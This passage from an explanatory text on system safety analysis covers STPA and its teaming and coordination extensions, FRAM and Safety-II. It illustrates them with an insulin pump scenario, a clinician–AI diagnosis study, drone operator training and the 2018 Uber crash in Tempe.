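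Leveson and Thomas say that some mistakes in the diagram have limited effect. If analysts label a control action as feedback, for example, they will usually find the same problems when they examine the feedback later. This later check doesn't help if analysts have left something out of the diagram, although the method encourages them to return to it as they learn more.

A hierarchy with the doctor above the nurse may also misrepresent a ward where nurses sometimes give a drug first and obtain the prescription afterwards. Leveson and Thomas answer that an arrow shows authority and a means of giving instructions, but does not imply obedience. People may disregard an instruction for good reasons, and arrows can skip levels or run sideways. Analysts can therefore draw the nurse's direct route to the drug if they know it exists, but those who have only read the procedures will leave it out.

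The consultant Harel (2026), in *STPD*, argues that the growing complexity of distributed systems of people and technology exposes a fundamental limitation of STPA. He proposes extending the method to the design of operations. A hospital ward that divides work differently by day and by night illustrates the problem in a simple form, because a single diagram may be accurate for only one of the shifts. STPA needs further additions to analyse teams in which several people and machines share control.

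### Step three: unsafe control actions

An unsafe control action is one that leads to a hazard in a particular context. There are four types: a controller may fail to give a needed action, give one that causes a hazard, give one at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or continue one for too long or too short a time. The table applies these types to one action by the pump and one by the nurse.

| Type | The pump delivers insulin | The nurse takes over from the pump |
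|---|---|---|
| Not given | The pump delivers no insulin while the feed is running and blood sugar is above target [H-2] | The nurse does not take over while the feed is paused and the pump is still delivering too much insulin [H-1] |
| Given | The pump delivers insulin at a rate learned during feeding while the feed is paused [H-1] | The nurse takes over while the pump is controlling blood sugar well and nobody is free to adjust the rate by hand [H-1, H-2] |
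| Wrong time or order | The pump raises the rate before the feed has restarted [H-1] | The nurse takes over only after blood sugar has fallen too far [H-1] |
| Wrong duration | The pump continues to deliver insulin for too long after the feed stops [H-1] | Not applicable |

The last cell is empty because taking over is a single act. If the nurse leaves the pump in manual mode for too long, that belongs under a separate action, returning control to the pump.

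The context has to describe the actual conditions. "The pump delivers insulin while wrongly treating the patient as fed" includes a cause, which belongs in step four. "The pump delivers insulin, causing low blood sugar" gives the result but omits the circumstances, so a designer would not know when the pump should behave differently. Analysts also keep an action in the table even if a safeguard exists, because STPA is a worst-case method. A low-glucose alarm may well protect the patient, but it may not work or may come too late.

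In STPA, analysts add the pump's normal behaviour to the table once they find a context in which it is dangerous, even if no one has made a mistake.

Leveson and Thomas describe the four types as provably complete. This is logically plausible because a controller either gives an action or doesn't, and an action it gives can be wrong in itself, in its timing or in its duration. However, there is no complete list of contexts, so an analysis can cover all four types and still miss the accident. The analysts had to supply the context "while the feed is paused" themselves.

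### Step four: loss scenarios

A loss scenario explains why an unsafe control action would occur, or why a safe one would not take effect. For the paused feed, it could read as follows:

*Staff pause the feed for a scan. The pump's process model still represents the patient as fed, because no feedback path reports the pause and the design treats feeding as continuous by default. The pump keeps to a rate that it learned during feeding. As blood sugar falls, the pump lowers the rate, but only to a limit that also presumes a running feed.*

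The scenario combines an outdated process model with a flaw in the control algorithm, the rules that set the pump's rate. Correcting only one would leave part of the danger. If the pump received a signal about the pause but kept its lower limit, insulin would continue to flow. With the limit removed but no feedback added, the pump would respond only once blood sugar had begun to fall. Leveson and Thomas warn against listing such factors separately, because analysts then overlook how they combine and the exercise becomes much like an FMEA.

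Other scenarios start from different gaps. When the nurse in the Graz and Zurich trial did not enter a falling reading, the feedback existed but did not reach the controller. The pump might also stop at the right moment while insulin already in the patient's body keeps acting, so that a safe control action takes effect too slowly.

The analysts can now write a constraint for the pump's designers:

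*When the patient's carbohydrate intake stops, or the pump has no current information about it, the pump must not use a rate or a lower limit that presumes feeding.*

A real constraint would include a deadline, based on how quickly blood sugar can fall. The wording deliberately leaves the solution open, so the designers could connect the two pumps, require the nurse to confirm what should happen to the insulin before pausing the feed, or adopt a different way of setting limits. The clause about missing information matters because a connection between the pumps could fail. The designers cannot stop all insulin whenever that happens, because some patients would then receive too little (H-2).

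Such constraints are useful partly because a team can test them. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) applies STPA to a clinical robot and lists interface improvements, timing limits, confirmation steps and procedural safeguards among the measures that can result.

 A hospital could check the insulin constraint by pausing a feed on a test bench and timing the pump's response.

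The same reasoning applies to staff who do not treat patients. Kim considered a hospital's IT team that does not update an alert for overdue laboratory tests after a drug's internal code changes. This can happen without anything breaking, because the team may think that another group has made the change, the approval process may be slow, or nobody may be responsible for it. The alert then stops appearing, and the IT team may take its absence as a sign that the rule is working. A doctor who relies on the alert could easily conclude that the patient has no overdue tests.

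### What the nurse believes

Basic STPA represents a person much as it represents a machine. The process model is the person's mental model, and the control algorithm is how they make decisions, which depends on training, procedures and experience. This discourages analysts from stopping at "human error", but France (2017), in a master's thesis at MIT, observed that STPA gave little guidance on why people behave as they do. In her extension, Engineering for Humans, analysts examine what the person believed, how they came to believe it, and how they chose what to do.

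*STPA Applied to Automotive Automated Parking Assist* (Green, Vernacchia and colleagues, 2016), a joint General Motors and MIT study, analyses a driver and a parking computer as one control system. One unsafe control action is that the driver does not brake when the computer fails to react to an obstacle. The driver may be wrong about the computer's state (it has switched itself off), its behaviour (it will not brake by itself) or the surroundings (there is an obstacle in the way). Or the driver may be right about all three and still not brake, perhaps because they are waiting for the computer to act or do not know that they can brake while it is on.

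For the insulin pump, the corresponding action is the nurse not taking over while the feed is paused. She may not know about the pause because a colleague made it. She may know about it but think that the pump stops insulin completely when blood sugar falls, or she may expect the patient back from the scan in twenty minutes when the wait is two hours. She may also understand the situation but wait because the pump has always coped before. Displaying the pump's lower limit would help correct the mistaken belief that insulin stops completely, but it would not help with the other explanations. Finding out which explanation applies is therefore more useful than a general instruction to monitor more carefully.

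*Engineering for Humans* (France and Thomas, 2017) applied the extension to pilots' control of the aircraft during stall recovery, using scenarios from the Air France 447 accident. It aimed to explain why unsafe behaviour can seem appropriate at the time. Thomas (2020) analysed another crash, in which a pilot raised the aircraft's nose at low speed. The pilot believed that the automatic throttle would "wake up" and add thrust, but the cockpit gave inadequate feedback about whether it would. A nurse who waits for the pump to respond is in a similar position.

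In the parking study, the driver had about as many ways to go wrong with more automation as with less. Green and colleagues compared four designs, ranging from one where the computer only steered to one where it also braked, changed gear, accelerated and detected obstacles. In order of increasing automation, they identified 42, 41, 38 and 44 unsafe control actions for the driver. For the computer, the number rose from 5 to 28. These counts don't measure risk, since one common action can matter more than ten rare ones, but they are a reason to be cautious about claims that a more capable pump will relieve the nurse of responsibility.

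Even with the extension, the quality of the results depends on the analysts. In her 2025 thesis, *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of Sociotechnical Systems*, Harrington warns that analysts without significant expertise in human factors may miss critical unsafe interactions. She developed a process to help them and demonstrated it on over-the-counter laboratory tests.

### A study of computer-aided diagnosis

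Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp (2026), in *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems*, applied STPA to a clinician who uses AI to interpret medical images. The AI suggests a diagnosis, a separate module explains it, and the clinician checks the suggestion and makes the final decision. The researchers started with five hazards:

1. The clinician relies too heavily on the AI.
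2. The clinician is unduly averse to its advice.
3. The AI's explanations are inconsistent or unclear.
4. Communication between the clinician and the AI breaks down.
5. The clinician's understanding does not match the AI's output.

From these they derived 12 unsafe control actions and 22 loss scenarios. In one scenario, the explanation is technically correct but does not fit the clinician's mental model, so the clinician misreads it.

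The analysis led to six design guidelines. Explanations should be clear, and clinicians should be able to ask for more detail. The system should show its status and its confidence in the diagnosis. It should encourage clinicians to trust it only as far as its reliability warrants, point out disagreements between different explanations, and avoid overloading the user. Hagiwara and colleagues linked each guideline to the unsafe control actions it addresses and built a prototype interface. These links are a strength of STPA because they let later readers find out why a feature exists before removing it.

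The evaluation measured how far different explanation methods agreed with one another on 40 images of skin lesions. It involved no clinicians and did not test whether any of this makes diagnosis safer. Two methods that highlight important image regions had an average overlap of only 0.13, where 0 means no overlap and 1 means identical regions. Two methods that score the importance of visual concepts agreed better, with an average similarity of 0.70. The researchers propose using low agreement to warn the clinician, but acknowledge that disagreement does not mean the diagnosis is wrong and that several methods can agree on a mistaken one.

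The proposed thresholds would make the region-based measure a poor warning. Hagiwara and colleagues count agreement of 0.4 or less as low, but the average agreement is 0.13, with a variance of 0.01. The great majority of images would therefore trigger the warning, and clinicians would probably learn to ignore it. In their worked example, a score of 0.363 prompts the clinician to look again at a suspicious mole. That score is nearly three times the average, so by this measure the explanations for that image agreed unusually well.

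The analysis also left out data quality, algorithm failures and the equipment that acquires the images. A narrow scope is legitimate, but this one separates over-reliance on the AI from the causes of the AI's errors. Over-reliance does most harm when the AI is wrong, and the analysis cannot show whether the AI tends to be wrong in the cases that the clinician also finds hard.

### Is over-reliance a hazard?

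By the definition in the *STPA Handbook*, "the clinician relies too heavily on the AI" looks like a cause of a hazard, because it describes one component rather than the state of the whole system. Leveson and Thomas similarly class a distracted operator as a cause.

Hagiwara and colleagues could reasonably reply that their system is the interaction itself, since analysts choose their own system boundary and over-reliance is a relationship between the clinician's trust and the AI's reliability. But "too heavily", like "unsafe", does not specify the condition to avoid. Inverting the hazard gives the constraint that the clinician must not rely too heavily on the AI, which no designer can implement as it stands.

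The analysis is also partly circular, because the researchers listed automation bias as a hazard at the start and then present it as a finding. It reappears among the unsafe control actions as a clinician accepting the AI's output without checking the reasoning.

A hazard closer to the Handbook's pattern would be "the patient's treatment is based on a wrong diagnosis". Over-reliance would then appear in step four as one possible cause, alongside unjustified distrust, a poor image and an error in the algorithm. The analysts could still focus on the clinician, but they would have to state openly that they were setting the other causes aside.

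Other researchers have had similar difficulty. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) discusses a caseworker who could overturn a wrong recommendation about someone's benefits but fails to do so. The study treats automation bias as a possible cause of that unsafe control action, and in the next sentence lists overtrust in automation as a systemic hazard. The label matters less than how it affects what analysts look for. Analysts who start from overtrust are likely to find remedies for overtrust and may never ask why the recommendation was wrong.

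### Deciding what to fix first

STPA can produce more scenarios than a hospital or manufacturer can address, and it has no equivalent of the risk priority number. Leveson and Thomas suggest ranking results by the losses they lead to. This helps to separate injuries from inconvenience, but it cannot rank the unsafe control actions in the insulin example, which all lead to the same loss. Hagiwara and colleagues grouped their loss scenarios into four areas and gave priority to interface design and clinicians' trust, because these directly affect the interaction. They gave lower priority to algorithmic limitations and system resources, without estimating which areas would harm more patients.

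Leveson objects to probabilities because they are often unavailable or misleading. In *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA*, she argues that historical data describe only the past. Even if the design stays the same, people almost always change how or where they use a system, and she considers it essentially impossible to estimate the effects of future changes. Leveson and Thomas add that people are bad at judging the likelihood of unusual events, and that project teams have dismissed realistic hazards as extremely unlikely. They cite an aircraft battery whose manufacturer expected its cells to vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

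This argument is weaker where records exist, as they do for blocked infusion lines. A hospital using STPA can still use its records to estimate how often a dangerous context arises. For example, tube feeding is known to be interrupted often enough that a designer has good reason to treat a paused feed as an everyday condition.

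## What if several people and machines share control?

One unsafe control action in the insulin pump analysis involves two controllers. The nurse does not take over even though the feed has stopped and the pump is still delivering too much insulin. Her inaction is dangerous only because of what the pump is doing. Analysts using basic STPA examine each controller's actions in turn, and they found this problem because someone included the pump's behaviour in the context of the nurse's action. The four steps do not require them to do this for every pair of controllers.

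Drawing the controllers as a simple hierarchy makes problems with shared control easier to overlook. The diagram gives each controller its own fixed set of actions and feedback, but on a hospital ward authority shifts. A nurse takes over from the insulin pump, gives control back, then goes on a break and leaves the patient to a colleague. Two controllers may also act on the same process, as when the nurse and the pump can both change the insulin rate. And staff often close one another's control loops. One nurse pauses the patient's feed, and an hour later another notices that the patient's blood sugar is falling. The loop works only if they talk, because the first nurse knows the cause and the second sees the effect.

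### Collaborative control

Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi (2023), in *Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory*, call this kind of work collaborative control. Their examples come from aviation. With an ordinary autopilot, the pilot sets a goal, supervises and intervenes if necessary. Designers now want machines to work more like crew members, for example in airliners flown by one pilot with help from the ground, or in groups of crewed and uncrewed aircraft.

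Their taxonomy describes the structure of an interaction along seven dimensions:

- whether the controllers are people, machines or both
- whether one supervises the other or they are peers
- whether they cooperate, compete or have mixed motives
- whether each can reach all of the others, only some, or none
- whether they exchange messages, merely observe one another, or have to predict what the others will do
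- whether their roles are fixed in advance, change during the work, or are improvised
- whether their designers developed them together or they first meet in the field

The insulin pump and the feed pump fall short on several of these, since they exchange no messages and may come from different manufacturers. An analyst who checked the pair against the list would have a good chance of noticing the missing signal about the paused feed.

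Kopeikin and colleagues also define nine dynamics, which are things that controllers do together or that change while they work. The examples here are from an imagined ward:

| Dynamic | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive alignment | The controllers' process models agree | The nurse and the pump both have the patient as unfed |
| Lateral coordination | Controllers coordinate directly with one another | Two nurses agree who will watch the pump during the scan |
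| Mutually closing control loops | Controllers complete one another's loops of action and feedback | One nurse pauses the feed and another measures blood sugar |
| Shared authority | More than one controller may take the same action | The nurse and the pump can both lower the insulin rate |
| Transfer of authority | Control passes from one controller to another | The nurse takes over from the pump |
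| Dynamic authority | Who may do what changes with the situation | At night the nurse may change a limit that only the doctor changes by day |
| Dynamic hierarchy | Who directs whom changes | In an emergency, the resuscitation leader directs the patient's usual doctor |
| Dynamic membership | Controllers join or leave the team | Scanner staff look after the patient for an hour |
| Dynamic connectivity | Links between controllers come and go | The pump loses its network connection in the lift |

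To try out the framework, the researchers classified 101 interactions from the aerospace literature, such as those between the collision avoidance systems of two aircraft. Systems still in development had more complex interactions than those in service. The researchers caution that the sample does not represent all systems, but the difference suggests that designers are moving towards arrangements that a simple hierarchy describes poorly.

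### Listing unsafe combinations

STPA-Teaming is the hazard analysis built on this framework. Kopeikin developed it under Leveson's supervision in a 2024 MIT doctoral thesis, *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers*. Analysts first add the nine dynamics to the control structure, then look for unsafe combinations of control actions, and finally look for the reasons a combination might occur.

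Suppose that a version of the insulin pump lets the nurse lower the rate by hand while automatic control stays on. The feed has stopped and blood sugar is falling. With one action and two controllers, there are four combinations:

| The pump lowers the rate | The nurse lowers the rate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | The patient receives too much insulin [H-1] |
| Yes | No | Safe if the reduction is large enough |
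| No | Yes | Safe if the reduction is large enough |
| Yes | Yes | The two reductions may add up to too little insulin [H-2] |

The top row is a gap, because each controller leaves the job to the other. The bottom row is an overlap. Either reduction might be right by itself, so analysts who examined the nurse and the pump separately could approve both and miss the hazard.

Kopeikin's procedure also covers transfers and mismatches of authority. A transfer goes wrong if the nurse thinks she has given control back but the pump is still in manual mode. A mismatch could arise if the hospital holds the nurse responsible for the patient's blood sugar but the pump does not let her change its lower limit.

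Timing can also make a combination unsafe. If the nurse lowers the rate and the pump then raises it back to the original level, the nurse may still believe she has dealt with the problem. Analysts therefore also compare the times at which each controller starts or stops an action.

To explain why a combination might occur, analysts consider each controller's internal reasoning, then the collaborative dynamics, then other causes. For the gap in the table, the pump might have no information about the feed (internal), and the nurse might assume that the scanner staff are watching the patient (membership).

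### The cost of listing combinations

The number of combinations grows quickly. With two controllers and two actions that either can take, there are four yes-or-no choices and so 2⁴ = 16 rows. Kopeikin and colleagues add eight rows for the order in which the controllers start and stop the actions. For *n* controllers that can each take the same *m* actions, the number of yes-or-no rows is 2 to the power of *n × m*:

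| Controllers | Actions each | Yes-or-no rows |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 2 | 64 |
| 3 | 3 | 512 |
| 4 | 4 | 65,536 |

Analysts would then have to examine each row in every relevant context, such as a running feed, a paused feed or a faulty sensor, and nobody can do this by hand for a whole ward.

Kopeikin limits the work with an algorithm that automates part of the listing and uses abstraction, which means dealing with groups of similar cases before individual ones. A simple version would be to ask first whether anyone on the team takes an action, and only later who. Two actions then give four groups, however many controllers there are. With two controllers, there are 16 detailed rows: nine in the group where the team takes both actions, three in each of the two groups where it takes only one, and one in the group where it takes neither. If analysts can show that a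 whole group is safe in a given context, they don't have to examine its rows individually.

This is hard to show. In the insulin example, the group "someone lowers the rate" sounds safe but includes the row in which both controllers lower it. Analysts who grouped the rows this way would have to check for overlaps before setting a group aside. They would still have to supply the contexts themselves, as in basic STPA.

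Actual teams are usually less symmetrical than the formula implies, because many controllers can take only some of the actions. Analysts can delete the impossible rows immediately. For example, if the feed pump cannot change the insulin rate, removing that choice halves the table.

### What the case studies found

Kopeikin applied STPA-Teaming to a team of crewed and uncrewed aircraft and found causal factors that a past hazard analysis of the same system had missed. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the extension to STPA was responsible. A second analyst can build on the earlier analysis and often finds something new whatever the method. A stronger test would have separate groups of analysts examine the same system, some using STPA and some using STPA-Teaming, and would also count what the STPA-Teaming groups missed.

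*System-Theoretic Process Analysis of a Novel Airborne Laser Communication System*, Bishop's MIT master's thesis from the same year, applies both methods to an early concept for laser links between aircraft. The loss it considers is a broken link, and the aircraft have to coordinate closely to keep their lasers aligned. The analysis identified flaws in coordination without neglecting more ordinary causes, such as component failures and unsafe decisions within single controllers. Because the system did not exist yet, nobody could check the resulting recommendations against what happened in use.

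### STPA-Coordination

Another extension, STPA-Coordination, dates from 2017. Its analysts check the team against nine elements that coordination needs, including authority, communication, predictability and common understanding, rather than starting with a list of combinations. Both approaches can reveal the same problem. For example, analysts may discover a missing message when they look for the explanation of a dangerous combination, or when they check whether the team has the communication it needs.

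Pennington, Johnson and colleagues applied the method to teams of people and autonomous systems in *Engineering safe human-autonomy teaming using STPA-coordination* (2025). A group at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment cites their work as showing that the method can model complex interactions between people and AI agents, and has since tried the method on drone operators in training.

*Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications* (Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues, 2026) examines a five-day certification course with a day and a half in the classroom, one day in a simulator and two and a half days of flying. Operators managed up to three drones and alternated between two roles. The mission operator assigned tasks to the drones, and the vehicle operator handled launch, landing and batteries. The drones could avoid collisions and land by themselves,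 and a fallback module made decisions when a drone lost contact.

The analysis drew on voice logs, system messages, observers' notes and debriefings, and concentrated on two sessions on 1 February 2024. Strong gusts cut one of them short. The operators completed the other under low cloud and in poor visibility. They followed the syllabus and the operating guidelines in both, but the researchers still found problems with coordination:

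- Operators sometimes could not tell whether a message was an order or a suggestion from a colleague, especially when they were switching roles. This delayed tasks.
- With several drones in the air, alerts such as "new detection" sometimes overwhelmed them, and they missed cues or responded late.
- They were unsure which sensor the drones would give priority to, and whether a drone would carry on with a task.

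The fallback procedures worked reliably when a drone lost its link or ran low on battery. The operators were uncertain about normal behaviour, so a test of the drones alone would not have revealed the problem. Stensrud and colleagues recommend an interface that shows who has authority and the status of each task, better filtering of alerts, and training in more varied scenarios.

These recommendations are sensible, but the study gives little reason to credit them to the method. The researchers chose STPA-Coordination because observers had already recorded coordination problems on the course, and it helped them organise these observations. They did not count the hazards it identified or compare it with ordinary STPA. They state that the resulting constraints and training improved the operators' coordination, but they report no before-and-after measurements.

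### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had installed its own driving software in a Volvo XC90, and an operator employed by Uber sat in the driver's seat to supervise it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) shows how responsibility for braking was divided among the software, the car's own safety system and the operator.

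The software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but classified her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, never as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of where she had been, so it repeatedly predicted that she would stay still or move along the next lane. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

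With 1.2 seconds left, the software determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to delay braking for one second in such an emergency, because a false alarm could otherwise cause a violent and unnecessary manoeuvre. During that second the software was to check the hazard while the operator took control, but it did not alert her when the second began. After the delay, the software still could not avoid the crash within its braking limits, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe. It sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown with 0.2 seconds left, in which a car at 40 mph travels less than four metres.

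Volvo had equipped the car with automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians and cyclists, but this system switched off whenever Uber's software was on. Volvo and Uber said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and because the car's brake module had no way to prioritize their commands if both systems tried to brake.

Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and Volvo had an interest in the result. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation, also tested a standard XC90 on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly.

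That left the operator, whom Uber expected to watch the road, keep her hands and foot close to the controls, and intervene in an emergency. According to the NTSB, she was to intervene only if a collision was truly imminent, which was also when the software held back its braking. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up again about one second before it. The investigators estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. They concluded that the probable cause of the crash was her failure to monitor both the road and the software. Contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators.

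Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each car. One watched the road and the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that made recording easier and gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. The operator sometimes had to look away from the road to use the tablet, and had no colleague to notice a hazard or phone use.

The two braking systems had overlapping authority, so Uber switched one of them off. This created a gap, since in some situations neither the software nor the car's own system would brake hard. After the crash, Uber resolved the overlap without leaving a gap. It moved its radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for which system has priority, so both could stay on.

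Uber also removed the one-second wait and raised the limit on how abruptly the software could brake. Even without the wait, the software would have needed 1.4 seconds under the old limit to go from no braking to its maximum permitted braking, and it had only 1.2 seconds.

### What each method would have led analysts to ask

None of the methods was part of the investigation, but its findings can be sorted by the kind of question that leads to them most directly:

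| Finding | Question | Method |
|---|---|---|
| The software misclassified the pedestrian | How could object recognition fail? | Component-failure analysis |
| The operator was looking at her phone | How could the operator fail to monitor the road? | Component-failure analysis |
| A change of class erased the pedestrian's earlier positions | What information does the software use to predict a path, and when does it lose it? | STPA |
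| The operator received no alert when the one-second wait began | How does the operator know that the software is not braking? | STPA |
| Volvo's braking was off while Uber's software was on | When would none of the three controllers brake? | STPA-Teaming |
| Nobody warned the operator when she looked away | What did the second person do for the team besides recording events? | STPA-Teaming |
| The operator was to act in the same second that the software waited | Do both know who has authority to act, and when? | STPA-Coordination |

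The software reported no sensor or system failures during the trip, and investigators found no mechanical fault in the car. A component-failure analysis limited to broken parts would have found nothing. A reasonably broad one would have included misclassification and inattention, which are failures in the ordinary sense and together explain much of the crash. It would still have been weak on the emergency braking, which Uber had switched off on purpose, making a list of the ways it could break irrelevant.

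Analysts using basic STPA could also have found the gap in braking if they had drawn all three controllers and written "while the other two are not braking" into the context. In STPA-Teaming they would not have to think of that case, because the method lists all eight combinations of three controllers braking or not braking, including the one in which nobody brakes.

Hindsight makes this exercise much too easy, because whoever fills in the table already knows that the accident involved a pedestrian, a bicycle and a phone, and can choose questions to match. Analysts in 2017 would have had to consider every other accident the car might have, with no sign that this row mattered more than hundreds of others. They might also have judged the gap acceptable, since an attentive operator could have filled it.

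Some of the important facts were known before the crash. Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators had reported meeting pedestrians who crossed away from crosswalks. Uber used motorised dummies to train operators for such encounters, but its software had no provision for them. Volvo and Uber both knew why the emergency braking was off. The trainers, software engineers and brake specialists might have connected these facts if they had analysed the system together using one diagram.

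Uber would still have had to act on the result. It knew that operators used their phones, because it had caught 18 of them on video between April 2017 and February 2018. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. The car in Tempe had the same kind of camera, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings, and the investigators found no evidence that anyone had checked this operator's recordings before the crash.

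## What does complexity science add?

Investigators of the Tempe crash concentrated on the trip that ended in a death. Researchers who draw on complexity science would also want to study the thousands of earlier trips on the same route, because they expect people to work in much the same way whether or not an accident follows.

### Why a list of failures is incomplete

*From Safety-I to Safety-II* (Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite, 2015) sets out this view for health care. It calls the conventional approach Safety-I, which defines safety as having as few things as possible go wrong. People who follow this approach look for the component that failed, whether a machine or a person, and remove the cause or add a barrier. Safety-II defines safety as the ability to succeed under varying conditions, so that as many things as possible go right. If a task fails once in 10,000 attempts, anyone who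 studies only the failure ignores 9,999 successes.

The case for Safety-II begins with the limits of procedures. Hollnagel and colleagues mention health systems with more than 2,000 policies, and argue that care would stop if staff had to consult them constantly. Staff instead adapt their work to the patient and to the time and equipment available. These adjustments are approximate but usually good enough. Occasionally, several of them combine to harm someone. Success and failure therefore both come from these adjustments, and a hospital that suppresses them to prevent failures will also lose some of the successes.

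Intensive care nurses sometimes give a drug before a doctor has prescribed it. An FMEA team would list "drug given without a prescription" as a failure mode, and might recommend a pump that cannot start without a prescription. The FMEA table has no column for patients who got an urgent drug in time because a nurse did not wait, so the recommendation appears to have no downside.

*The complexity of failure* (Dekker, Cilliers and Hofmeyr, 2011) applies similar reasoning to accident investigations. People commonly blame a system's failure on one of its components, such as a person who made an error, and credit a spectacular success, such as the landing of an Airbus A320 on the Hudson River, to individual heroism. Complexity theory treats performance in both cases as an emergent property of the system. Dekker and colleagues acknowledge that this view can clash with what people regard as a legitimate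 investigation. A bereaved family, for example, may well want to know who made the mistake.

### Drift towards the boundary

Adjustments can also add up over time. In 1997, the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen suggested that people seeking efficiency tend to migrate towards the boundary of safe operation. Leveson (2026) explains this idea in *Safety-III*, writing that people usually discover the boundary only by crossing it. Often they don't notice even then, because crossing it does not always cause an accident. Someone who skips a step without harm concludes that the step was unnecessary.

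Suppose nurses back up the insulin pump's sensor by measuring blood sugar by hand every 60 minutes, and a patient whose feed stops is in danger after 80 minutes. On a busy ward the interval grows to 75 minutes, but a check still comes within 80 minutes of any stoppage. If the interval grows to 90 minutes, the next check comes too late for one stoppage in nine, and at 120 minutes it comes too late for one in three.

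A hospital that counts only incidents would see no difference between checking every 60 minutes and every 75, although the margin has shrunk from 20 minutes to 5. This is a good reason to study ordinary work, but it also complicates the praise of flexibility in Safety-II, because the adjustments that keep the ward running are also using up its margin. A single study of how well the work is going would not reveal this trend.

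### How FRAM describes work

*The Functional Resonance Analysis Method* (Hollnagel, 2018) explains how to apply these ideas. Analysts focus on how people actually do the work (work-as-done) rather than how procedures describe it (work-as-imagined). They look for risky combinations of ordinary variations in the work, then recommend how to manage them.

A function is something that a person, an organisation or a machine does to achieve a result. Analysts name it with a verb and describe it with up to six aspects. For the level 5 insulin pump, one function is "to adjust the insulin rate":

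| Aspect | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What starts the function, or what it transforms | A new blood sugar reading |
| Output | What it produces | A new insulin rate |
| Precondition | What must be true before it starts | The barcodes match |
| Resource | What it needs or uses up while it runs | Insulin in the syringe |
| Control | What guides or regulates it | The limits on the rate |
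| Time | When it must happen, or for how long | The interval between adjustments |

Two functions are coupled when the Output of one is also an aspect of the other, such as its Input or Precondition. For example, the blood sugar reading is the Output of "to measure blood sugar" and an Input of "to adjust the insulin rate". Hollnagel's free software automatically draws a line between aspects whose names match, and puts a red ring around any aspect that has no counterpart. If someone writes "the patient is being fed" as a Precondition of adjusting the rate, the ring stays until the team adds a function that provides the food.

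Hollnagel says that the method itself ensures a complete model. The software can do this only in a narrow sense, because it puts a red ring around items left unconnected but can't flag something nobody mentioned, such as food.

Analysts describe variability mainly through a function's Output, which can come too early, on time, too late or not at all, and can be precise, acceptable or imprecise. By default they treat technology as stable, people as varying quickly and widely, and organisations as varying widely but slowly. Treating technology as stable suits an ordinary syringe pump, but analysts would have to override that default, as Hollnagel allows, for a pump that learns each patient's needs and changes the rate by itself.

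Analysts also decide which functions to treat as background, meaning constant for the duration of the work. These usually include staff competence and written instructions. Treating them as constant keeps the diagram manageable but hides drift, since both can change over months even if they don't change during a shift.

A FRAM model contains all the couplings that could occur, while an instantiation contains only those that do occur in a particular situation, such as a night shift with one nurse on a break. ICAO (2024), the UN's civil aviation agency, advises that a detailed model typically contains several instantiations, one for each state of the system. The model alone cannot show which functions will vary together, so Hollnagel tells analysts to look for dangerous combinations only in an instantiation.

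### An ordinary afternoon with the insulin pump

A small model of the insulin pump scenario might include five functions:

| Function | Carried out by | Ordinary variation |
|---|---|---|
| To order insulin treatment | Doctor | The doctor gives an order aloud and writes it up later |
| To feed the patient | Nurse and feed pump | Staff pause the feed for scans and procedures |
| To adjust the insulin rate | Insulin pump | The rate changes with the readings, within limits |
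| To check blood sugar by hand | Nurse | The check is late when the nurse is busy |
| To take the patient for a scan | Colleague | The scan takes longer than planned |

In one instantiation, a doctor who has to hurry to another patient tells the nurse to stop the insulin if the feed stops, and plans to write the order down later. Shortly afterwards the scanner becomes free. A colleague who did not hear the order pauses the feed, as the scan protocol requires, and takes the patient to the scanner. The next hand check is due during the scan, so it happens 40 minutes late. The pump keeps delivering insulin in the meantime.

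Each of these variations would probably have been harmless alone. The colleague would have stopped the insulin if the order had been in writing, and a check done on time would have caught the falling blood sugar. If the feed had been running, neither the spoken order nor the late check would have mattered much.

A fault tree could represent this with an AND gate that joins the paused feed, the spoken order and the late check. Analysts who draw the couplings are more likely to notice that the scan contributed to all three problems. It interrupted the feed, delayed the check and moved the patient to someone who had not heard the order. It would therefore help more to ask, before any patient leaves for a scan, what should happen to the insulin than to remind nurses to be punctual.

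### What a study of infusions found

In *Using FRAM to explore sources of performance variability in intravenous infusion administration* (2020), Furniss, Nelson and colleagues applied the method to a 20-bed intensive care unit in the English Midlands. Clinicians and safety specialists met about once a month from September 2018 to May 2019. They identified 38 functions and found that the most important variability was in ordering, giving and double-checking drugs.

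Doctors sometimes gave orders aloud because a patient needed a drug immediately or because they were too busy to write. Nurses sometimes continued an infusion before the new order arrived, because the old one was running out and no doctor was free. Patients could be on 10 to 20 infusions at once, with too few lines into the body for all of them. Nurses then gave some drugs faster than normal to make room for others, and occasionally used an access site in poor condition because delaying an urgent drug seemed worse.

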